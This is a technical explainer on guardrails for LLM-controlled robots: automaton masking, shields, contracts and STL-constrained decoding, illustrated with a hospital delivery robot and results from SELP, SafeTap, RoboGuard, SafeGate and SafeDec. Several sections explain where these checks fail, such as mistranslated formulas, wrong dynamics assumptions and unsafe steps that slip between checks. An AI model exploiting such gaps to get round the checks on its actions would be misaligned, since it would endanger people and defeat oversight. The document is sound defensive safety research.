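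Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was one of the critiques Ammann addressed, called the scheme "vaporware" in a comment on her post and dismissed the idea that useful over-approximations of the real world are feasible. He supports monitoring, but argued that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too strong, because a guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful when something checks the assumption. His more serious complaint is that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the scheme is feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is important.

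The most practical defence of the scheme is to choose problems that are easier to verify. Dickson doubted that anyone could prove a DNA-synthesis machine harmless, because this seemed to require simulating a human body for years. In another comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that the machine could reject any sequence missing from a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. Software can enforce such a list without modelling biology, just as the delivery robot's layer can enforce a speed limit without modelling patients. The people who write the list still have to judge which sequences are safe.

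Hatfield-Dodds said he would like to see a demonstration project. Moon and Varshney have since provided one for software, although PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action and their proof includes no model of the physical world. According to a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a programmer can prove that a robot's code will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that the code won't harm anything else, they would first have to describe everything it might affect.

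## How can a sequence of valid commands be checked against rules?

The hospital's isolation ward houses patients with weak immune systems, so the delivery robot must visit the disinfection bay before it enters. Suppose the LLM plans `go(isolation_ward, 0.9)` followed by `go(disinfection_bay, 1.5)`. Both commands are well-formed and comply with the ward speed limit. The plan would be good in the opposite order, but in this order the robot exposes the patients before it is disinfected. A check on one command at a time can't find the fault, because whether `go(isolation_ward, 0.9)` is acceptable depends on whether the robot has already visited the bay.

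When a request comes with several rules about order, a language model can write a plan whose steps are each valid but whose order breaks the rules. *SELP*, a paper by Wu, Xiong and colleagues from the 2025 robotics conference ICRA, describes a test in which GPT-4 was given a list of rooms for a drone to visit and five rules. All eight steps in GPT-4's plan named real rooms, but the plan broke the rules by sending the drone to the black room before the orange one, and to the purple and blue rooms after the green one.

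### Writing a rule about order

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about the order of discrete events. LTL builds formulas from propositions, which are true or false at each step. Let $i$ be true at a step that sends the robot to the isolation ward, and $d$ at a step that sends it to the disinfection bay. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time:

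| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,a$ | $a$ is true at the next step |
| $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | $a$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\,a$ | $a$ is true now and at every later step |
| $a\;\mathsf{U}\;b$ | $b$ is true at some step, and $a$ is true at every step before it |

The obvious formula for "do not enter the isolation ward before disinfecting" is $\neg i\;\mathsf{U}\;d$. But U requires $d$ to happen, so the robot would have to visit the bay even on a day with no errand to the isolation ward. A weaker operator, W, removes that requirement:

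$$\neg i\;\mathsf{W}\;d \;=\; (\neg i\;\mathsf{U}\;d)\;\vee\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg i$$

The robot can break this rule only by entering the ward at a particular step, so a finite record of its commands is enough to show a breach. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) explains that the same is true of a class of formulas called safe LTL, and that software can convert each formula into a finite automaton that recognises every breach. "Eventually return to the charging bay" is outside this class, because a robot that hasn't returned yet may still do so. If the plan has a last step, a program can check the charging rule when the plan ends.

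### Following a plan through the automaton

The automaton for the disinfection rule needs three states. Each row of the table gives the next state for each kind of command:

| Present state | `isolation_ward` | `disinfection_bay` | Any other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Broken | Disinfected | Not disinfected |
| Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

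The robot starts in the first state. Suppose the LLM gives 70% probability to the isolation ward as its first destination, 20% to the disinfection bay and 10% to everywhere else. The isolation ward leads to "Broken", so the decoding software masks it, which leaves 67% for the bay and 33% for everywhere else. If the software picks the bay, the automaton moves to "Disinfected". The isolation ward is now available, and the LLM can complete the plan with the same two commands it would have used without the mask, but in the safe order.

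Unlike the grammar masks described earlier, this mask depends on previous commands. With the ward speed limit built in, the grammar allows 790 commands at every step. Until the robot has been to the bay, the automaton removes the three that go to the isolation ward, leaving 787.

An engineer could get the same effect with a precondition in a symbolic planning language. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) checks each action that an LLM proposes against hand-written preconditions in PDDL. The hospital's engineers could define a fact called `disinfected`, set it to true on every visit to the bay, and require it for entry to the isolation ward. This is easy for one rule, but when many rules interact, someone has to decide which facts about the past to keep. Converting LTL to an automaton determines those facts automatically.

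### Masking unsafe steps in a plan

SELP (Safe Efficient LLM Planner) applies this kind of mask to a language model that plans for drones and robot arms. One LLM translates the user's request into LTL, and a program converts the formula into an automaton. A second LLM then writes the plan one step at a time. In an example from the paper, the model picks landmark A, but a rule requires B first, so the software masks A and the model picks again until it chooses a valid step.

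SELP also blocks steps that break no rule yet but make the task impossible. One of the drone's rules is that it can never visit the orange room after visiting the blue room. If the task includes both rooms, going to the blue room first doesn't break the rule, but it leaves the drone unable to finish. The formula contains the task as well as the rules, so the software can detect this by checking whether any path leads from the new state to an accepting one. The automata for the drone tasks averaged 354 states and more than 21,000 transitions, too many to inspect by hand.

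Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 drone tasks and 500 tasks in which an arm moved coloured blocks into boxes. They ran the tests in simulation, and counted a plan as safe if it satisfied the whole request:

| Method | Safe drone plans | Safe arm plans | Time to plan a drone task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 74.0% | 140.7 s |
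| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s |

Safety Chip, an earlier system from *Plug in the Safety Chip* by Yang, Raman and colleagues, also follows the plan through an automaton. But when a step would break a rule, it explains the violation to the LLM and asks for another step. Compared with Safety Chip, SELP cut unsafe plans from 15.6% to 4.8% for drones and from 26.8% to 6.4% for arms. SELP's abstract reports these improvements as 10.8% and 20.4%, meaning percentage points. Exhaustive search considers only plans that satisfy the formula, but it often ran out of time.

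Comparing SELP with and without masking gives a better estimate of masking's effect than comparing SELP with Safety Chip, because SELP also uses a planner trained on these tasks and a more elaborate translation method. Masking added 14.4 percentage points for drones and 24.0 for robot arms.

SELP's drone plans all completed their visits, but 4.8% broke the user's rules, even though masking should make every plan satisfy the formula. The translator produced the wrong formula for about 2% of drone requests, which could account for some of these failures. Wu and colleagues don't explain the rest.

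### Correcting commands with a shield

SELP needs access to the planner's probabilities and takes seconds to plan. A walking robot that receives 50 commands a second needs a faster check. It could use a shield, which is built from a formal rule and replaces any proposed action that would break that rule. The containment layer that reduced the delivery robot's speed to the local limit was a simple, hand-written shield.

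Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, presented at a 2026 conference on knowledge representation, generated a shield automatically for a simulated four-legged robot. An LLM translates each request into a 17-bit command that sets the gait, speed, turning direction, posture and pattern of footfalls. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery level and any outside disturbance. The rules include

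$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$$

and a ban on jumping when the battery is low. Others concern order, such as a rule that the robot must slow down after moving at high speed.

Rodríguez and Sánchez's software treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings can take any values that the model permits. The software looks for a strategy that lets the robot satisfy every rule whatever the surroundings do, and if none exists, the rules are unenforceable. The strategy becomes a finite-state machine that runs alongside the LLM. If the machine is in state $q$, the surroundings are $e$ and the LLM proposes action $a$, the machine outputs an action $a'$ and moves to a new state $q'$:

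$$a' = \lambda(q, a, e), \qquad q' = \delta(q, a', e)$$

When $a$ is safe, $a'$ equals $a$. If the LLM proposes speed 5 on slippery ground, $a'$ has a speed of 3 or less.

Solving the game in advance lets the shield act before a breach becomes unavoidable. If the delivery robot could slow down by only 0.3 m/s per step, a shield for the ward speed limit would have to start slowing it several steps before it reached a ward, while it was still obeying every rule.

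In principle, the same method could generate the robot's entire controller. Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against this because a model of terrain, contact and disturbances that was small enough to solve would be too crude to control walking. The shield therefore leaves most decisions to the LLM. The shield's guarantee still depends on assumptions about the surroundings, such as a limit on how much the slope can change between steps, which a kerb could exceed.

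In 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, the robot broke its rules 495 times when a person gave it instructions through the LLM. With the shield, it broke none. When another LLM gave the instructions, the shield reduced violations from 560 to zero. These results confirm that the software enforced its rules, but the same rules defined what counted as a violation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a real robot would stay upright.

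In another test, people gave the robot instructions unrelated to walking, such as "Show us how nervous you are". The LLM turned every one into a well-formed command, but without the shield the robot broke its rules 123 times.

The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is plausible because it mostly looks up entries in a table. Some other figures are harder to believe. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated each instruction in less than 4 milliseconds, but a request to a large hosted model normally takes far longer. In the test with unrelated instructions, the shield changed about 7% of commands, yet the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. If these speeds are on the command's scale of 0 to 15, changing 7% of the values could lower the average by only about one, so something else must also have slowed the robot.

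A shield can also replace a command with one that is safe but useless. If the LLM sends the undisinfected delivery robot to the isolation ward, sending it to the pharmacy instead would satisfy the disinfection rule without advancing the errand. To make the shield choose the disinfection bay, an engineer would have to add a preference for commands that advance the errand.

### Applying general rules to the present scene

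The disinfection rule names two places on the hospital's map, but many safety rules are more general. For example, "Do not block an emergency exit" can be checked only after a person or a system has identified the exits.

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a separate LLM to turn general rules and a description of the scene into LTL formulas about particular objects and places. If the hospital's map marks `door_4` as an emergency exit, the LLM could write $\mathsf{G}\,\neg p$, where $p$ means that the robot is parked at `door_4`. RoboGuard then checks the proposed plan against the formulas. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that satisfies the formulas and changes the original as little as possible. In tests designed to elicit unsafe plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

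RoboGuard's guarantee applies only to the formulas its LLM writes. If the map doesn't mark `door_4` as an exit, or the LLM misses the label, RoboGuard has no rule against parking there.

SafeGate, the system described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), adds a decision about whether the robot should attempt the task. An LLM lists the hazards of a request, taking into account the task, the surroundings and the person being served. The software matches each hazard to a human-written template. Fixed rules then determine whether SafeGate authorises the request, asks for more information or refuses.

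An authorised task gets a contract made from the matching templates. For the delivery robot's trip to the isolation ward, the contract could contain:

- an **invariant**, which must hold in every state: the cabinet is closed while the robot is moving
- a **guard**, which must hold before a particular action: the robot has disinfected itself before it enters the isolation ward
- an **abort condition**, which stops the robot as soon as it becomes true: someone is within 30 centimetres

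Before the robot acts, a program calculates the state after each planned action and checks it against the contract. It then repeats the checks with real observations while the robot carries out the plan. After a breach, the robot stops and accepts no further actions from the planner. SafeGate can therefore detect a cabinet door that opens unexpectedly during a trip, which a check of the plan alone would miss.

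Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's authorisation step on 230 written tasks. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe tasks and 77 of the 83 safe ones. SELP authorised 26 of the unsafe tasks and RoboGuard authorised 39. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also authorised none of the unsafe tasks, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. The remaining tasks were ambiguous, and SafeGate asked for more information on only 28.3% of them.

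RoboGuard's 39% in this test is far above the 2.5% in its own test, which suggests the results depend heavily on which hazards the testers choose. SELP is at a particular disadvantage because it enforces the rules in a request but does not check whether the request itself is acceptable. "Bring the bottle to the person" contains no rule for SELP to enforce, even if the bottle contains bleach. Obi and colleagues also created the benchmark and the first set of hazard templates.

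The 230 tasks did not test the contracts. Obi and colleagues tried them on a real robot and reported that the invariants were useful, but gave no success rates. The contracts' benefit is therefore much less certain than the authorisation step's.

### Proving the wrong formula

The main objection to all these systems is that a plan can provably satisfy a formula that doesn't match what the person meant. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a verifier can then report no violations for an unsafe plan and give users false assurance.

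The disinfection rule has this problem. In the automaton above, one visit to the bay permits every later visit to the isolation ward. The robot could disinfect itself on Monday and go straight from an infectious patient to the isolation ward on Friday. If the hospital meant "before each visit", the formula should be

$$(\neg i\;\mathsf{W}\;d)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\,\bigl(i \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg i\;\mathsf{W}\;d)\bigr)$$

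In its automaton, each visit to the isolation ward returns the robot to the "Not disinfected" state. Both formulas are valid LTL and plausible translations of the original sentence.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that language models usually write valid formulas but often get the meaning wrong. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, asked models to translate household safety rules and used automata to check whether each result was logically equivalent to a reference formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved the output of small models with constrained decoding and relevant examples, among other methods. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) used more complex requirements, with a list of permitted propositions for each one. These results come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the models:

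| Study | Model | Valid LTL | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 84.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with its additions | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |

Without the additions in *LTLGuard*, 10.0% of Mistral-7B's formulas were valid and 7.1% had the right meaning. The additions led the model to produce many more formulas that a robot's software would accept, but over half of those had the wrong meaning.

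Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable alternative readings, since a single reference formula can't represent every sensible interpretation of a sentence. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) therefore judged formulas manually in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, using their own translations only as guides. But a robot has to act on one interpretation, and a reasonable one can still be wrong for a particular hospital.

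Models also make several kinds of mistakes. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, the most common errors by general-purpose models were using propositions that didn't match the context and inventing new ones. A mask could exclude invented names, but not the name of the wrong ward. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) likewise found that existing systems translated the logical structure accurately but struggled to connect the formulas to a particular environment. Models can also get timing wrong. For an aerospace requirement in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a formula of the form $\mathsf{G}(\text{mode} \rightarrow \text{output})$, which wrongly required the system to set the output as soon as it entered the mode.

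### What voting can catch

SELP tries to avoid translation errors by choosing among many candidate formulas by vote. It asks an LLM to explain and paraphrase the request 20 times, then generates ten formulas from each paraphrase. A program groups logically equivalent formulas, even if they look different, and SELP uses a formula from the largest group.

In the paper's example, a user wants the robot to visit B immediately after any visit to A. Most of the paraphrases preserve this meaning and lead to formulas containing $\mathsf{G}(A \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,B)$. One paraphrase changes it to "visit A first, and visit B afterwards", which leads to $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{F}\,B)$. That formula, which is discarded in the vote, requires a visit to A and lets the robot go elsewhere before B.

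Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone requests and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm requests. The reason it can help so much is easiest to see with only two competing formulas. If each of $n$ independent attempts is right with probability $p$, the probability that the right formula gets more than half the votes is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each attempt has probability $p = 0.6$ of being correct, a vote over 200 attempts picks the correct formula more than 99% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, it does so less than 1% of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional errors, but it makes a misreading more likely to be chosen if the model makes it in most attempts.

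The attempts also aren't independent, because they all come from the same models and the same original sentence. If the LLM usually takes "before disinfecting" to mean once and for all, most of the 20 paraphrases will preserve that reading, and the hospital will get the first automaton. Newcomb and Ochoa measure consistency by how often a model gives the same formula when asked five times, so a model that gives the same wrong formula every time gets a perfect score.

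SELP's accuracy figures also come from requests that suit voting. Wu and colleagues created the test requests by converting LTL formulas into English and having GPT-4 paraphrase them, so each request had a known right answer. A hospital manager's request may leave out information that voting cannot recover, such as how long a disinfection remains valid.

Other systems ask for help when the translation is uncertain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula by having an LLM answer a series of questions. When the LLM is unsure, the system consults a second model and then, if necessary, the user. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the method aims to translate correctly with probability at least $1-\alpha$. That probability is an average over requests from the same distribution, so even with $\alpha = 0.05$, an unusual rule about an isolation ward may have less than a 95% chance of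 being translated correctly.

Hospitals could also have an expert approve each rule. Yang and colleagues required this for Safety Chip, citing evidence that even experts find it easier to check an LTL formula than to write one. This would be practical for the hospital's safety rules, which change rarely, but not for every request a nurse makes during a shift. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that could combine approved safety rules with automatic translation of requests. It translates each new request into a formula, then checks whether every behaviour the formula permits also satisfies a library of safety rules. If not, the check returns a counterexample that helps an LLM correct the formula. If the LLM mistranslates a request into a safe trip to the wrong ward, the formula would still pass.

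Counterexamples could also help people who don't know LTL. Software could find a plan that only one of the two formulas for the disinfection rule permits, then prompt the manager: "May the robot go to the disinfection bay, the isolation ward, ward 3 and then the isolation ward again?" Her answer would show which formula matches the rule she meant.

### When the plan is right but the movement is not

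Even the right formula protects patients only if its propositions match what happens in the hospital. Yang and colleagues assume that Safety Chip always has the correct truth value for each proposition. If the sprayer in the disinfection bay is empty, the delivery robot's automaton still moves to "Disinfected" after the robot visits the bay.

Zhan and colleagues checked both plans and simulated movements in virtual homes. GPT-5.5's plans satisfied the safety rules in 89.9% of cases, but its movements did in only 67.3%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 91.9% and 55.0%. The two checks used different sets of tasks, so the differences don't measure exactly how much less safe the movements were than the plans. But some hazards appeared only in the simulated movements, such as a phone getting wet or a lit candle too close to paper.

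The delivery robot can break the disinfection rule in the same way. The automaton allows `go(pharmacy, 1.5)` before the robot has disinfected itself, because the pharmacy isn't the isolation ward. If the shortest route to the pharmacy runs through the isolation ward, the robot will enter the ward undisinfected, and an automaton that reads only the commands will stay in the "Not disinfected" state.

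## Can decoding take account of where a command would take the robot?

To detect that `go(pharmacy, 1.5)` would send the delivery robot through the isolation ward, software has to predict the robot's route. The hospital's engineers could have the motion planner compute a route to every place in advance and, while the robot hasn't been disinfected, mask any place whose route enters the ward. More simply, they could stop the motion planner from routing the robot through the ward until it has been disinfected.

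Neither remedy works for a policy that turns camera images directly into movements, because there is no planned route to inspect. The policy picks one small step at a time, and each step is well-formed regardless of where it would take the robot. Researchers have therefore extended constrained decoding to mask steps based on where the robot would end up.

### From tokens to positions

When a decoder enforces a grammar, it knows the exact result of adding a token. `go(path` followed by `ology` is always `go(pathology`. A robot's next state also depends on the world in which it moves, as Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, point out. The decoder therefore needs a dynamics model, a function $f$ that predicts the next state $x_{t+1}$ from the present state $x_t$ and an action $a_t$:

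$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the hospital gives the delivery robot a navigation policy with three actions: move forward 0.2 metres, turn left 30 degrees, or stop. A common dynamics model for wheeled robots is the unicycle model, in which the state consists of a position $(p_x, p_y)$ and a heading $\theta$. If an action moves the robot a distance $d$ and turns it by $\Delta\theta$, then

$$p_x' = p_x + d\cos\theta, \qquad p_y' = p_y + d\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta$$

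A robot at (40, 25) that faces north and moves forward will reach (40, 25.2). If a forbidden area begins 25.1 metres north of the map's corner, the step breaks the rule. If the robot faced east, the same token from the policy would take it to (40.2, 25), which is allowed.

### Scoring a movement against a rule

Linear temporal logic can express "never enter the isolation ward", but its propositions are only true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities over time. Its basic statements have the form $\mu(x) \ge 0$, where $\mu(x)$ is a number computed from the robot's state $x$. To require a distance of at least half a metre from the ward, $\mu(x)$ would be the distance in metres minus 0.5.

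STL also adds time limits to the operators. $\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the next ten seconds, and $\mathsf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\varphi$ means that it holds at least once in the next 60. According to Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Maler and Nickovic introduced the language in 2004, and Donzé and Maler described its scoring system in 2010. The score, called robustness and written $\rho$, measures how strongly a path satisfies or violates a formula:

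$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu \ge 0,\, t) &= \mu(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) &= \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\bigr) \\
\rho(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the delivery robot is 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 metres from the ward at four successive measurements. Subtracting the required half-metre gives 1.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. "Always" takes the lowest of these values, so the path scores −0.2, which means the robot came 20 centimetres too close. If the rule had been to get at least half a metre away at some point, "eventually" would take the highest value and the path would score 1.5.

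*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states a theorem that a path with a positive score satisfies the formula and a path with a negative score violates it. The theorem applies only to the path that the software evaluates. If the software checks the robot's position only at the end of each 0.2-metre step, the robot could clip the corner of a forbidden area between two checks without affecting the score.

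Scores also have units, which matters when a rule combines several quantities. For a force limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores −1 and one of 500 newtons scores −300. If the same rule also sets a minimum distance, joined by "and", the combined score is the minimum of a number in newtons and a number in metres, so a trivial excess of force can outweigh a serious breach of the minimum distance. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each violation by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. With a scale of 200 newtons for force, the two contacts get severities of 0.005 and 1.

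Fan and colleagues used these scores to measure how often vision-language-action policies break rules about motion and contact. They recorded simulated robot arms performing standard tasks, then checked each recording against up to eight kinds of rule. The limits included 200 newtons of contact force, five millimetres of movement for objects that the robot had no reason to touch, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object in the gripper. For each task, they left out any rules the robot had to break, such as the tilt limit when putting a bottle in a wine rack.

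Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful episodes included a violation, depending on the policy. The simulated robots accepted and executed all of these actions, so all of them would have passed a format check.

These rates depend on the limits that Fan and colleagues chose, some of which are strict enough to count pushing a salt shaker six millimetres as unsafe. But the comparison between policies suggests that training for task success doesn't reliably produce safe movement. GR00T-N1.7 completed 24.8 percentage points more of the tabletop tasks than the older OpenVLA, but obeyed the rules in 72.0% of episodes, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

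### Masking steps that lead somewhere forbidden

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025; later at ICML 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL) scores while a navigation policy is choosing its actions. It needs the policy's logits and a dynamics model but no retraining, so an engineer can add a rule on the day the hospital closes a corridor.

The paper first defines the ideal result. Let $\pi(a_{0:T})$ be the probability that the policy gives to a whole sequence of actions, and let the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the path that results from a sequence satisfies the rule $\varphi$ and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal distribution is

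$$Q(a_{0:T}) = \frac{\pi(a_{0:T})\;\mathbf{1}[x_{1:T} \models \varphi]}{\sum_{a'_{0:T}} \pi(a'_{0:T})\;\mathbf{1}[x'_{1:T} \models \varphi]}$$

This removes every sequence that breaks the rule and preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the rest, which is also the aim of grammar-aligned decoding for text. Computing it is even less practical for a robot than for text. Even with only three actions, there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of 50 steps, and the policy's later choices depend on camera images that don't exist yet.

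SafeDec therefore works one step at a time. For each action $i$, it predicts the next state and adds it to the path so far. In the strict version, called hard constrained decoding, the logit $z_i$ becomes

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the extended path violates } \varphi \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the delivery robot is facing a forbidden area 0.1 metres away, the closest it has been. The policy's logits are 2.0 for forward, 1.0 for left and 0.5 for stop, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. The dynamics model predicts that a forward step would put the robot 0.1 metres inside the area. Masking forward raises left to $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+e^{0.5})$, or 62%, and stop to 38%.

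The softer version, robustness constrained decoding, lowers the probability of unsafe actions without removing them. It computes the robustness $r_i$ of each extended path, turns it into a weight, and adds a multiple of the weight to the logit:

$$w_i = e^{\alpha r_i}, \qquad z_i' = z_i + \beta w_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weight responds to the score, and $\beta$ controls how much the weight matters compared with the policy's preference. In the example, forward scores −0.1, while left and stop each score 0.1 because neither changes the robot's position. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.37 for forward and 2.72 each for left and stop. The new probabilities are 14% for forward, 54% for left and 33% for stop.

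Kapoor and colleagues argue that this lets the robot keep options it may need when the dynamics model is wrong, since an action that looks slightly unsafe may be safe. But the robot can also still choose an action that is a real violation. If the same choice came up five times during a trip, the chance of entering the forbidden area at least once would be $1 - 0.86^5$, or about 53%.

Both versions also need a separate procedure for recovery. "Always" takes the worst score on the whole path, so if a porter pushes the robot into the forbidden area, every continuation violates the rule. The hard mask would then block every action. The soft version would give the same weight to all actions that didn't take the robot deeper into the area, so it wouldn't favour those that led towards the exit.

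### What happened in simulated homes

Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, on tasks such as finding a sofa in a simulated home. The policies choose from a fixed list of small movements, so every action is well-formed. The researchers placed regions at random in each home and imposed one of four rules: avoid certain regions, visit region 1 before region 2, never return to a region after leaving it, or stay inside permitted regions.

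The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three policies, each from 200 episodes. It omits one column because hard masking satisfied every rule in every episode.

| Rule | Obeyed, no constraint | Obeyed, soft | Task success, no constraint | Task success, hard | Task success, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid regions | 72–77% | 83–93% | 82–82.5% | 72.5–81% | 76–83.5% |
| Visit in order | 71–76% | 89–95% | 80–81.5% | 70.5–73% | 75–79.5% |
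| Never return | 82–84% | 94–96% | 79–81% | 69.5–76.5% | 74–80% |
| Stay inside | 68–78% | 80–95.5% | 81–81.5% | 67.5–76.5% | 71.5–80% |

Without constraints, the policies broke the first three rules in 16% to 29% of episodes and the last rule in up to 32%. The policies had not been given these rules, so the figures measure how often their ordinary behaviour conflicts with a new restriction.

Hard masking lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 percentage points, but an episode counted as a success if the robot finished its task, even if it broke the rule on the way. FLaRe without constraints avoided the forbidden regions in 75.5% of episodes, so at most 75.5% can have been both safe and successful. With hard masking, every episode was safe, so the 81.0% that succeeded were both. In five of the 12 combinations of policy and rule, hard masking must have produced more episodes that were both safe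 and successful. In the other seven, whether it did depends on how often the unconstrained policy broke the rule and failed the task in the same episode, which the paper doesn't report.

Another baseline checked each action after the policy chose it and replaced any that would break the rule with a default, such as turning in place. This follows Simplex, an established design in which a simple backup controller takes over from a more capable one. The baseline also satisfied every rule, but the task completion rate was 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher with hard masking. Masking does better because it falls back on the policy's next preference. When the path ahead is blocked, the policy may favour the turn that leads around the obstacle, while a fixed default can leave the robot turning on the spot.

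Hard masking, like the shield for the four-legged robot, was judged by the same rules it enforced. In a more independent test on a different benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues wrote STL rules for fragile and dangerous objects but scored the results with the benchmark's own safety cost. For SafeVLA, a policy trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour, hard masking cut the average cost from 0.205 to 0.015 and lowered task success from 86.5% to 82.0%. For FLaRe, it cut the cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. Evidently, the rules or the predictions missed some of what the benchmark penalises.

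These results also show that training and decoding can work together. *Logic-VLA* (2026) goes further by training a policy that also takes a temporal-logic rule as input. Such a policy could plan around a forbidden area from the start, while a policy without the rule might repeatedly drive up to the edge until the mask stops it. But training only makes the policy more likely to follow the rule and doesn't guarantee that it will, so an engineer would still want the mask.

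### What the proof assumes about the robot

The abstract of *SafeDec* claims that actions "provably satisfy STL specifications under assumed dynamics". The proof therefore holds only if the robot moves as the dynamics model predicts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety methods for robots, calls this kind of guarantee "narrow but strong", since it holds only for the rule and interface that engineers have written down.

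To test the effect of errors, Kapoor and colleagues added random noise of 0.01 metres and one degree to each step, equal to 5% of a forward movement and 3.3% of a turn. They describe the resulting drop in rule satisfaction as relatively small. This result is encouraging for small random errors, which partly cancel out, but many real errors are always in the same direction. If the delivery robot's wheels were 20% larger than the size set in its software, it would move 0.24 metres in every 0.2-metre step. After 50 forward steps, it would be two metres beyond the predicted point unless it corrected its position estimate.

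The method also requires an accurate estimate of the robot's position when it makes a prediction. If the estimate is three metres out, the decoder will keep the robot out of the wrong stretch of corridor, even with a perfect dynamics model. Engineers can allow for a known maximum error by enlarging the forbidden areas. A margin of half a metre on each side would leave only one metre of a two-metre passage, which might be too narrow for the robot.

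Finally, the unicycle model predicts only the robot's own movement. That is enough for a rule against entering a room, but not for a rule about keeping away from patients, who can move.

### Safe steps into a dead end

Even with perfect predictions, a sequence of safe steps can leave the robot with no safe way to finish its task. Suppose the delivery robot must not enter the isolation ward, and its policy steers it into a service corridor that ends at a locked door. Every step along the corridor obeys the rule, so checking individual steps would not detect a problem. But if the policy never turns the robot around, the delivery is bound to fail once the robot enters the corridor.

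Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues call such a move a safe dead end. They define it relative to the policy, so a move can be a dead end for a policy that never turns back even if another controller could get out. To rule out dead ends, a decoder would need to know what the policy is likely to do after each possible action $a$. The paper measures this with the feasible-future mass:

$$Z(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the task ends safely and successfully}\}\; e^{\beta R(\xi) - \lambda C(\xi)}\Bigr]$$

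Here $\xi$ is a random future in which the robot takes action $a$ and the policy then chooses every later action. $R$ and $C$ are the reward and safety cost of that future, and the constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set their importance. If both constants are zero, $Z(a)$ is simply the probability that the robot will finish safely after taking action $a$. Leaving aside rewards and costs that arise immediately, the ideal decoder chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

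$$\pi(a)\,Z(a)$$

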